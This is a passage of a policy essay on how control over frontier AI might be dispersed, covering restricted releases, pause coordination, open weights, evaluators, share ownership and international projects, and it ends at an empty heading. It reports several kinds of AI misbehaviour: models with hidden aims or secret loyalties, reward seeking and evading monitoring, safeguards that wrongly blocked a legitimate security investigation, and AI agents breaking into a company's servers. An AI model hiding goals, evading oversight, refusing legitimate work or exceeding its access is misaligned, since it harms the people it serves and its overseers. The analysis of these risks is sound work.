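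Kapoor and Narayanan expect the change to cause some pain. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI. They want experts to use AI to test such systems for weaknesses, and organisations to pay outsiders who report flaws. For biological weapons, they would put defences at the steps after someone gets information from an AI. Suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA, officials could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could test both defences by trying to get past them.

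Nonproliferation and resilience are less opposed than this exchange suggests, because the value of a delay depends on how defenders use it. If hospitals repaired 10% of their remaining vulnerable computers each month, a four-month delay would let them fix about a third. At 2% a month, they would fix only 8%. Restricting a model therefore achieves little without investment in repairs, which can make even a short restriction worthwhile if they are fast.

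The biggest weakness in the case for resilience is that governments may not act on it. Legislators would have to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of organisations to fix their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government isn't known for being good at this. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, which is one reason extraordinary measures are tempting. Whether people can manage these dangers therefore depends on institutions as much as technology, and so far the institutions have done much less than Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

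### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic tried nonproliferation and resilience together. It decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks by itself. Anthropic gave selected organisations access, and in Project Glasswing it let partners such as Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase use the model to repair important software before others had similar models.

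The restriction probably did some good. Defenders got the tool first, and when a company patches widely used software, it also protects people without access to Mythos. It also didn't require a licensing law or an emergency order. But the restriction was temporary. By June, Anthropic was selling Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, to the public, and open-weight models were only months behind the frontier in hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient by itself, since a small hospital has no team like Apple's to use early access.

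Anthropic also chose which organisations to protect, without a public mandate to do so. A partner could in principle have used the model to attack others before they could defend themselves. The few months' head start that helps defenders can also help people planning an AI-enabled coup, if they are among those with access. An independent body could choose the partners and monitor how they use the model. This would disperse control over access without making the model public, which would keep the capability away from criminals.

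Encryption is another example. In early December 2026, after recent advances in cryptography, US security agencies issued a joint statement, and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for, and that the results could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. The response was still a resilience measure, since everyone has to replace their own encryption. A privately held lead would give others time to do so, as long as those who held it warned them.

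### Obedient superintelligence for one person or for many

If AI keeps improving, resilience will also have to work against much stronger systems. In 2026, two LessWrong writers, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, debated whether it would be safer for one person or many people to have a superintelligence that obeys its owner. They exchanged and revised their statements privately for about ten rounds over a month before publishing them.

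Herd thinks a single owner would be less dangerous than many. Herd believes that most people wish others more good than ill, and that the struggle to gain and keep power is what has corrupted rulers. Someone whose power was completely secure could be generous without risking it, and might become a better person over time. Herd still puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10%. But if many people had such systems, any of them could order one to invent new weapons or build an even stronger AI. Preventing this would require watching everybody, which would concentrate power again.

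Cousin_it replies that subjects have usually fared worse when rulers had more power over them. King Leopold II of Belgium, for example, treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. An owner who didn't need people's work might replace them with creatures more to his taste. Cousin_it also argues that what it takes to threaten the whole world keeps changing, because defenders get better technology too. Someone might design a virus in a basement, but another person's AI could find the cure.

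The harm depends mainly on whether a single successful attacker could do irreversible damage before anyone else could respond. If so, the numbers favour Herd. Suppose a single ruler has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a thousand people each had a superintelligence and decided independently, the risk would be lower than 5% only if each person had less than about a one in 20,000 chance of launching such an attack. This calculation would not apply if other people's systems could reliably stop attacks, but they would have to stop every kind of attack, including those using weapons that nobody has thought of yet, and there is no good reason to be confident that they could.

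The evidence for Herd's hopes about a single owner is also weak. The students who led anonymous followers in the Swiss experiment ran no risk of being overthrown, and many of them still took extra money at the followers' expense. Cousin_it offers better historical evidence on this point, such as the end of British India's famines after independence. But that evidence doesn't support giving superintelligence to everyone, because independence gave Indians a say over their government without giving each of them a weapon that could destroy it.

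Both debaters would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence, and Herd later wrote that their main points were compatible. One can oppose both putting an elite in charge and giving everybody a system capable of taking over the world. A reader suggested a middle option in which almost anyone could use a powerful AI, nobody could use it to make weapons of mass destruction, and the public would have a say in the restrictions. That seems better than either extreme, though somebody would still have to enforce the restrictions.

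### Whether fewer developers find restraint easier

A pause needs every leading developer to take part, so it should be easier to agree on when there are fewer of them. If each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to pause, the chance that all of them agree is 73% with three developers and 12% with twenty. The events of late 2026 give some idea of how well a small group coordinates in practice.

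On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. They also write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps prevent concentration of power. They therefore want several companies to keep competing but slow down together. OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models in September, and says it did so at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

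A shared limit requires a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of text after pre-training, and a lower score is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to over 45%. Models learned to do advanced mathematics and hacking over the course of this seemingly small gain.

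Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that this one has serious drawbacks as a limit. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, can greatly improve a model without changing its score. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's scores with an index of overall capability:

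| Model | Logarithm of perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below 0.88 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the score, and that a limit on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to seek rewards in unintended ways. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based inside companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

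Mint's *Explained* notes that Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. So the disagreement is more about how to set a limit than whether to have one. It still shows that having few developers doesn't solve the technical problem. Two companies that both say they want limits could not agree on what to measure, and Pachocki had set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Each company also has a commercial reason to prefer a measure that would restrain its rivals first.

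Checking compliance would also be difficult. OpenAI calculates its scores with its own private code, so outsiders can't verify them, and its proposal leaves open how it would be enforced, as the Greek site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Publishing the scores also gives competitors more information about OpenAI's progress. In the race model, letting five teams learn each other's capability raises the risk from 1% to 22% when skill matters a lot, but lowers it from 72% to 67% when risk-taking matters more. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can keep teams from building the trust they need to reach an agreement. Sharing such data is therefore most likely to help if an agreement follows.

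Companies have shown some restraint without one. Besides OpenAI's pause, Anthropic chose to wait at least six weeks, until January, before pre-training its next top model, although smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This is evidence that competition leaves some room for caution. But the pauses were short, and a company that accepts a delay of six weeks might not accept one of a year.

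The leaders also can't maintain a limit alone for long. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether open-weight developers would accept a shared limit. If those developers refused, they would reach the limit themselves after some months, and the leaders would then have to give up either their lead or the limit. Three companies might manage a short pause to improve their monitoring, but for a long one they would need everyone close behind them to stop as well.

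Amodei has concluded that only a law can ensure that most developers comply. A law can bind thirty American companies just as well as three, so the number of developers would matter less, at least within one country. Under Amodei's proposal, a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous in testing. The most optimistic company could no longer decide for everyone whether a model is safe enough to release. But one regulator could also stop every company at once, whether its reasons were good or bad.

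## Choosing ways to spread control

Governments have to weigh the dangers of few and of many controllers before anyone knows whether AI is a normal technology.

### Choosing without knowing whether AI is normal

Suppose a government can either spread control over frontier AI or restrict it to a few. The losses in this table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter:

| | AI is normal | AI is not normal |
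|---|---|---|
| Spread control | 1 | 10 |
| Restrict control | 4 | 6 |

If *p* is the chance that AI is normal, spreading control has an expected loss of *p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 9*p*. Restricting it has an expected loss of 4*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 2*p*. Spreading control has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

The value of 6 is based on the assumption that the few people in control mostly behave well. Someone who thinks they may abuse their power might replace the 6 with 9. The expected loss from restricting control is then 9 − 5*p*, and the threshold falls to 25%. Two people who both think there is a 40% chance that AI is normal could therefore recommend opposite policies, only because one of them trusts officials and chief executives more.

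One compromise is to let several outside bodies inspect private models. Suppose this leads to a loss of 2 if AI is normal and 7 if it isn't. The expected loss is then 7 − 5*p*, which is lower than that of either original option when *p* is between 33% and 75%. The compromise can therefore be the best policy for someone who is unsure whether AI is normal, even though one of the original options would be better if they knew.

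This calculation leaves out whether a decision can be reversed. Nobody can recall published weights, whereas a government can lift a restriction, though officials often keep powers they no longer need. If better evidence is likely within a year or two, that is a reason to start with reversible measures.

### Open-weight release

Publishing a model's weights spreads control over providing and directing the model, but users still depend on the developer for the next one. Because many companies can host the published model, competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

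A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, shows why having a model's weights can matter. After OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers, the company tried to investigate with Claude, but the safeguards on Opus and Fable wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing partly that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign. Some signatories have a financial interest because they sell chips or hosting to people who run open models, but the Hugging Face case supports their argument.

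The main drawback is that attackers can also remove the safeguards. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). We don't know how many of these attacks would have happened without the model.

Open-weight release can also fail because developers stop publishing. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so one government could cut off much of the supply. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The thresholds for models include 10^26 calculations in training, two trillion weights or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls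 could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Companies could still sell foreigners access over the internet, but they could withdraw that access later. Alibaba has already released its latest flagship model without the weights. Tencent and Moonshot AI took the milder step of reducing their models' hacking abilities before release.

Leading AI companies want Congress to exempt them from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. To make the American supply of open-weight models more reliable, the Manhattan Institute suggests that, in return, these companies should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. It admits that only a narrow range of models may be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. That range could disappear as models improve.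 The bargain might also concentrate development by letting the leading companies work together more closely.

It is easy to spot when the supply of open-weight models is failing, because developers release their flagship models without weights and open-weight models fall further behind the frontier. Misuse is harder to spot because it is often discovered only after an attack.

### A publicly funded research commons

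Konwinski wants to add a new kind of developer, a research commons that would bring together scientists from many institutions. It would need frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He compares it to the early internet, where researchers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee created systems that anyone could build on without permission. He also argues that medicine and aviation became safer because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

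The argument about mistakes is more convincing than the comparison with the internet. A communication protocol costs almost nothing to copy, whereas Konwinski himself says that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Existing public facilities are tiny compared with those that frontier developers use. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 chips roughly as powerful as the H100, or about 0.3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of that year.

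Konwinski accepts that a commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would lead its researchers to methods the companies overlook. With less money, a commons would do little to disperse the development of the most capable models. It could do more to increase the number of people who understand frontier AI well enough to contradict a company. But gaining that understanding requires access to the companies' models, which the companies could take away. Anthropic's hidden restriction of June 2026 applied to the kind of research a commons would do.

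A government that pays for the commons might try to choose its research or staff. It would also be a sign of failure if scientists left for private companies or published mostly on models that the companies had stopped using long ago. By late 2026 the commons was still mainly a plan. At a meeting called Open Frontier in June, scientists from universities and companies had resolved to build it.

### Access for several independent bodies

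A company can keep its weights private and still let outsiders test or use the model. This changes provision only slightly, but it means more people know enough to object. Companies and governments have tried this approach more than most of the alternatives. METR has studied Anthropic from the inside, government institutes have tested many models, and selected organisations have used Mythos Preview for defence. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as a commitment to host embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, though the company would slow down only if the whole industry did.

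How much evaluators can find depends on their access to a model and its training data. In an experiment published in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

It also matters how many evaluators must object before anything happens. Suppose there are five, each with a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one. If they judge independently, the results are:

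| Objections needed | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.8% | 41% |
| Two | 97% | 8% |
| Three | 84% | 1% |

If five reviewers can object to an AI release, a sensible rule might let one objection trigger a short delay and a public explanation, but require two or three to block the release. Having five reviewers would help much less if they all relied on the same tests.

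More access also makes a leak more likely. Companies can reduce this risk by letting some groups test a model on secure premises and giving others only the tools they need to fix their own software.

This approach fails if the company chooses friendly evaluators or can end their access when it dislikes their findings. Warning signs include heavier redactions, shorter visits and years of reports that never change a release. Anthropic redacted much of METR's best evidence, which is a bad sign, but METR could still publish its criticism of the company's risk report. Evaluators would be more independent if the law gave them a right to enter and someone other than the company paid them.

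### Rules against illegitimate use and several suppliers

None of these measures would stop an official who already has legitimate access to powerful AI from using it to seize power. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend audits for secret loyalties and rules that forbid AI systems from helping with such attempts. Developers would train their models to follow the rules, and governments would agree to them in contracts. This would spread control over how AI is used, because one person's order would no longer be enough for certain uses.

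Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that US government employees already work inside defence companies' plants to monitor production and quality, and that the government can force companies to put its orders first. But these powers protect the government from its suppliers, so auditors meant to protect citizens from the government would have to report to someone outside the chain of command, such as a legislature or a court. The rules would also have to be written into law, since the Pentagon has refused to let Anthropic set conditions on how it uses Claude.

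Buying from several suppliers gives further protection, but only if the systems can check one another. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of selling a secretly loyal system. The chance that all three systems are compromised is 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 20 if the army buys from a single supplier. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. If each system controlled its own drones, buying from three suppliers could make a coup easier, because a small force can be enough to carry one out. Important orders should need approval from at least two systems and a person, so that one compromised system can't act alone.

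This costs money and makes the systems slower, which armies will dislike. It may also give no real protection if two suppliers have built on the same model or trained on each other's outputs. An auditor can test for some of these failures by planting a fault and checking whether anyone finds it. Frequent emergency exemptions, or one supplier doing most of the critical work, would be clearer signs of trouble.

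### Wide share ownership

Bostrom proposes spreading ownership of the companies instead. In his open global investment model, one or more companies would work under their home government's rules to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. People, pension funds and governments worldwide could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The home government would promise not to nationalise the companies, and they could put some data centers abroad to make seizure harder. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several would be better, and he describes the model as close to how things already work.

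He expects two main benefits. Rival countries would have less reason to race or sabotage a project if they owned part of it. Decisions would also need the support of both the company and its government, while a state project needs only the government's.

Bostrom also thinks property rights are more reliable than treaties. The United States cut Britain off from nuclear technology in 1946 despite their wartime agreements. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue for it. One of his examples shows the limits of this protection. The government seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877, and the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Foreign shareholders might likewise get compensation long after it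 was too late to influence how a government used AGI.

Bostrom argues that wide ownership would be fairer than a national project, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be about 0.96 for an American project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population.

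Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is the best test so far of whether spreading ownership also spreads control. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company raised about $117 billion after costs. Part of this came from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies, most of which supply it with chips or computing capacity. Their new shares carry no vote on general matters. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic through such shares. Anthropic's investors also include a state fund, GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves (GIC, 2026).

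The founders kept 50.1% of the general votes. If the shares carrying the other 49.9% are distributed as unequally as shares in general, the Gini coefficient of votes is roughly 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91), or 0.955, about the same as for Bostrom's national project. Even this figure understates how concentrated control is, because the founders win every general vote when they agree. One of Bostrom's readers called public listing a key step towards his model, but Zinner notes that Anthropic's listing increased the founders' voting power. The summary of Bostrom's model on LessWrong rates concentration of power in the version with several companies as "very low", which seems far too low unless the votes are spread as widely as the profits.

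Wei Dai also objects that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and investors who added to the risk of extinction. He turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to add to that risk. Bostrom replies that society shouldn't retroactively punish people who followed its rules, but that governments could raise taxes on extreme gains. Another reader sees nothing in the model to deal with a company that tries to take over the world. Bostrom replies that the government could watch for this, and that a government project might also attempt a takeover.

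A third objection, raised by a commenter, is that people who own part of a leading AI company lose money if they support regulation that lowers its value. Bostrom wants powerful people to invest because they would then defend the company against seizure, but the same motive would lead them to oppose a costly safety rule. Wide ownership could therefore weaken one of the two vetoes he relies on. Signs of this would be legislators with large holdings, or shareholders who keep receiving dividends but never win a vote against management.

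### One allied or international project

Some researchers would concentrate development in a single project and try to disperse control within it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks three options: private companies, an American national project, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility between states and preventing misuse. It comes second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the last one matters a great deal because the other advantages depend on the project going ahead. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and which is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

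Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a more detailed, tentative proposal for such a project. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI and forbid frontier training anywhere else on their territory. China could join later. A monopoly would let the project slow down at dangerous moments, and the other members would make it harder for one country to become a dictatorship.

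The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or choosing the AI's basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States and at least five other founders would therefore have to agree. The United States alone could block a major decision, and so could any four of the other founders. Whether the United States could make a particular decision alone would therefore depend on who decides which decisions are major.

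The allies would also need a way to stop the United States from taking over. Forethought would put half of the data centers outside the country and give all the founders access to switches that can shut the data centers down. It would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. If one government could use the switch alone, it could sabotage the project. A design in Bostrom's paper avoids this by keeping the data centers running as long as enough countries send them a coded message.

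Such switches might not survive a serious dispute, because American soldiers could enter the American data centers and engineers could try to remove the switches. An even bigger weakness is that the allies' bargaining power comes from their chips, money and scientists, which the United States might no longer need once the project succeeded. Britain was in much the same position in 1946, when the United States stopped sharing nuclear weapons research with it.

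*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what safeguards an American government project would need, without recommending such a project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each model before training, after pre-training, before internal use and before it received wider access to computers or data. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, as workers on a Toyota production line can, but a longer halt would need approval from more senior staff. Staff could also challenge a decision anonymously through a representative.

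These safeguards protect well against honest mistakes, but less well against a president who ignores the board or replaces its members. If AI took over the research, there would also be fewer staff to stop a run. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause.

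No allied or international frontier project exists yet, so the evidence comes from comparisons with other technologies. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the organization through which many countries jointly built a satellite network. But Bostrom notes that Intelsat never had a monopoly, since the Soviet Union and its allies built their own system. An AI project that left out China might similarly end up racing against it. With no comparable Western competitor to expose the project's mistakes, outsiders could find it hard to notice if it were failing. The members should worry if their inspectors lost access to a data center, or if officials began to treat major decisions as routine.

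### Which means suit which fear

| Fear | Most suitable means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A developer withdraws a model or secretly makes it worse | Open-weight release | Users still depend on someone for chips and the next model |
| A leader uses AI to seize power | Rules, audits and several suppliers | The leader may claim an emergency and ignore the rules |
| One developer makes an irreversible mistake | Evaluators who can block a release | Companies may limit what they see |
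| Criminals get a dangerous capability | Restricted access, with investment in resilience | Somebody has to choose who gets access |
| Only company staff understand frontier AI | A research commons | It will have much less compute than the companies |
| Most people get no share of the profits | Wide share ownership and taxes | Profits may spread without any power |
| Companies or countries race each other | One allied project | It concentrates development, and rivals may stay outside |

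A person who thinks AI is probably normal can support open weights and a commons with fairly little downside. Someone who thinks it probably isn't, and who trusts the few leaders as little as the many developers, has a harder choice. Evaluators and rules against illegitimate use suit that person best, because they let more people refuse a dangerous step without letting more people take one. Open-weight release lets more people take dangerous steps without adding people who can refuse them, so it makes sense to publish a model's weights only after independent evaluators have found that criminals could do little more with it than with models they already have.

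## Judging partial success

Nobody is likely to spread control over frontier AI completely, so voters and governments will have to judge partial results. A country might go from three developers to five, or let outside auditors into companies that used to do all their own testing. Counting the companies or auditors isn't enough to tell whether either change is a success.

### Five questions to ask in order

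1. What would have happened otherwise?
2. For the decision that matters, did the deciding group grow or the blocking group shrink?
3. Are the new holders of power independent of the old ones?
4. Did power only move to another small group?
5. Would the change survive an emergency or a sudden lead?

Suppose three chief executives can each release a frontier model alone, and a new law requires each to first get approval from three members of a five-person panel.

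The law's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If two of the three companies already followed the same five experts' advice, the law changed only the third. Comparisons with the past can also make a good policy look bad. If the effective number of developers fell from 4.5 to 3.5 after a reform, but would otherwise have fallen to 2.5, the reform worked even though control became more concentrated. We can't observe the 2.5, so the best way to estimate it is usually to look at a similar company or country that the reform didn't cover.

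On paper, the law does well on the second question. Approving a release now takes four people, the chief executive and three panel members, instead of one. Previously nobody outside a company could stop its release, and now any three panel members can. But the answer depends on the decision being considered. A fourth company, for example, would make it harder to keep a capability from the public but no harder to train a dangerous model.

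Four people share control over a decision only if they can disagree. If the companies choose and pay the panel, and three of its members never vote against a client, the chief executive still decides alone. It helps to know whether a panel member has ever refused a request and what happened to them afterwards.

Suppose instead that one minister appoints the panel and can dismiss all of it. A chief executive then needs only the minister's support, so two people decide instead of four. The minister can also stop all three companies without asking anybody. Control over releases has spread a little, but a lot of power has moved to the minister.

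Power can shift in this way even if the number of companies stays the same. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires departments to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Soldiers have good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off their systems during a battle. But a developer that can withdraw its model has a veto over how the military uses it. If only the government can grant the approval, that veto passes to the government, which removes one obstacle to an AI-enabled coup.

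Emergencies are a hard test of safeguards because, as 80,000 Hours warns, people in authority may remove the ones that have become inconvenient. If a minister can suspend an oversight panel by declaring an emergency, the panel offers little protection against that minister. A suspension that ends after 30 days unless a court renews it would be much harder to abuse.

If one company suddenly pulled far ahead, the panel could fail even if everyone obeyed the law. It might not be able to test the company's models without the company's help, and the minister might not dare to offend the only supplier. Checks that work because the leading company needs customers, staff or allies would be the most likely to fail. Control over physical inputs such as chips or electricity might last longer.

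Scoring each answer and adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a panel of twenty people who all obey the chief executive does very well on a simple count but offers no protection.

### How the aim changes the verdict

Preventing abuse may take only a few vetoes. Suppose each person with a veto has a 60% chance of recognising and blocking an abusive order, independently of the others. The order gets through 40% of the time with one such person, 6.4% with three, and about 1% with five. A judge, an auditor and a legislative committee could therefore block nearly as many abusive orders as a hundred officials, as long as they are independent and find out about the orders in time.

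Those few people would not make the decisions legitimate to anyone who thinks the public should have a say in its own future. Legitimacy requires wide participation or representatives the public can dismiss. California tried wide participation in May 2026, when it opened Engaged California, an online programme for discussing policy, to every resident. Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people may use AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026).

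Many people take part in this programme, but they have little influence because officials can ignore the results. The group that decides whether to release a model is the same size as before. Someone who wants to prevent a coup should therefore give the programme almost no credit, while someone who cares about consent could call it a modest start. Its pilot, after the Los Angeles fires, led to 19 recommendations for government action. The number that officials carried out would be better evidence of influence than the number of people who took part.

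Reforms with other aims have to be judged differently. Catching mistakes requires people who understand the technology and don't all think alike. Sharing the profits requires many owners, which open global investment could provide without giving most of them any control. It's best to choose the aim before looking at the result, because almost any reform succeeds at something.

### When a middle result beats both extremes

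Some people would call five developers a failure because it is far from fifty, and others because it is more than one. An invented example shows why both could be wrong. Suppose that a lone developer has a 30% chance of abusing its power without anyone stopping it, and that each extra developer halves this risk by exposing or resisting the others. Each developer also has a 2% chance of doing something reckless, and one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, as in the unilateralist's curse. With *n* developers, the two risks add up to

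0.30 × 0.5^(*n* − 1) + (1 − 0.98^*n*)

| Developers | Unchecked abuse | Reckless act | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.078 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.096 | 0.115 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.183 | 0.184 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.332 | 0.332 |

The second developer removes 15 percentage points of abuse risk and adds only 2 points of recklessness risk. The fifth removes 1.9 points and adds 1.8, so it barely lowers the total. The sixth removes 0.9 and adds 1.8. With twenty developers, the total risk is slightly higher than with one.

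The sum treats the two harms as equally bad and double-counts the case where both happen. If abuse were twice as bad as recklessness, the best number of developers would rise only from five to six. The chance of recklessness matters much more. If it were 10% for each developer, the best number would be two, and if it were 0.1%, the best number would be nine. We don't know the real chance nearly that precisely, so the example can't justify having exactly five AI companies, but it does show that the best available result can be far from both extremes.

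All this assumes that developers act independently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failures may become correlated if important institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. The effect on the sum depends on the way in which developers are alike:

| Developers | Independent | All obey the same official | All make the same safety mistakes | Alike in both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
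| 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 0.039 | 0.320 |
| 10 | 0.184 | 0.483 | 0.021 | 0.320 |

If the developers all obey one official, adding more doesn't reduce the risk of abuse, but each of them can still be reckless, so five are worse than one. If they rely on the same safety test but remain willing to expose one another's abuses, adding developers always helps. If they all obey one official and rely on the same safety test, the number of developers makes no difference.

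Real developers are probably somewhere in between. If there were a 50% chance that five developers would act as one in both respects, the sum would be 0.5 × 0.320 + 0.5 × 0.115, or about 0.22. Five would still be the best number, but their benefit over a single developer would be halved.

Ideally, then, developers would share high safety standards but answer to different people. But the calculation slightly overstates the benefit of shared standards, because it considers only whether a reckless act happens, not how many companies make the same mistake at once.

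### Why a step towards the ideal can make things worse

Even if the ideal is many developers with strong outside checks, a move in that direction may not help. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the other conditions can make the outcome worse.

Suppose a factory can sell *Q* tonnes of paint at a price of 100 − *Q* dollars per tonne. Each tonne costs $20 to make and causes $50 of pollution damage to the neighbours. The factory is a monopoly, so it keeps the price high by producing less than competing firms would. One reform would break up the monopoly, which would push the price down to the producers' costs. Another would tax each tonne by $50 to cover the damage. The net benefit to everyone, including the neighbours and whoever gets the tax money,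 is 30*Q* − *Q*²/2.

| | Tonnes sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly without the tax | 40 | $400 |
| Competition without the tax | 80 | −$800 |
| Monopoly with the tax | 15 | $337.50 |
| Competition with the tax | 30 | $450 |

Either reform alone makes things worse, but both together make them better. The monopoly's high price accidentally limits pollution, so removing the monopoly also removes that limit.

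Control over AI could work similarly. A lone developer has no rival to race against, which partly makes up for the lack of anyone outside who could stop it. Splitting that developer into twenty companies without creating outside checks would be like breaking up the monopoly without imposing the tax. Creating a powerful regulator while there is only one developer also carries a risk, because whoever controlled the regulator could then control all frontier AI.

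The theory of the second best doesn't show that partial reforms usually fail. If each tonne of paint did only $10 of damage, breaking up the monopoly alone would raise the net benefit from $2,000 to $2,400. Opponents of a reform therefore can't defeat it just by citing the theory. They have to identify an accidental benefit of the present arrangement and show that the reform would remove it. 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk of concentrated power in mind rather than work on it directly for now, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

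### The White House Accord

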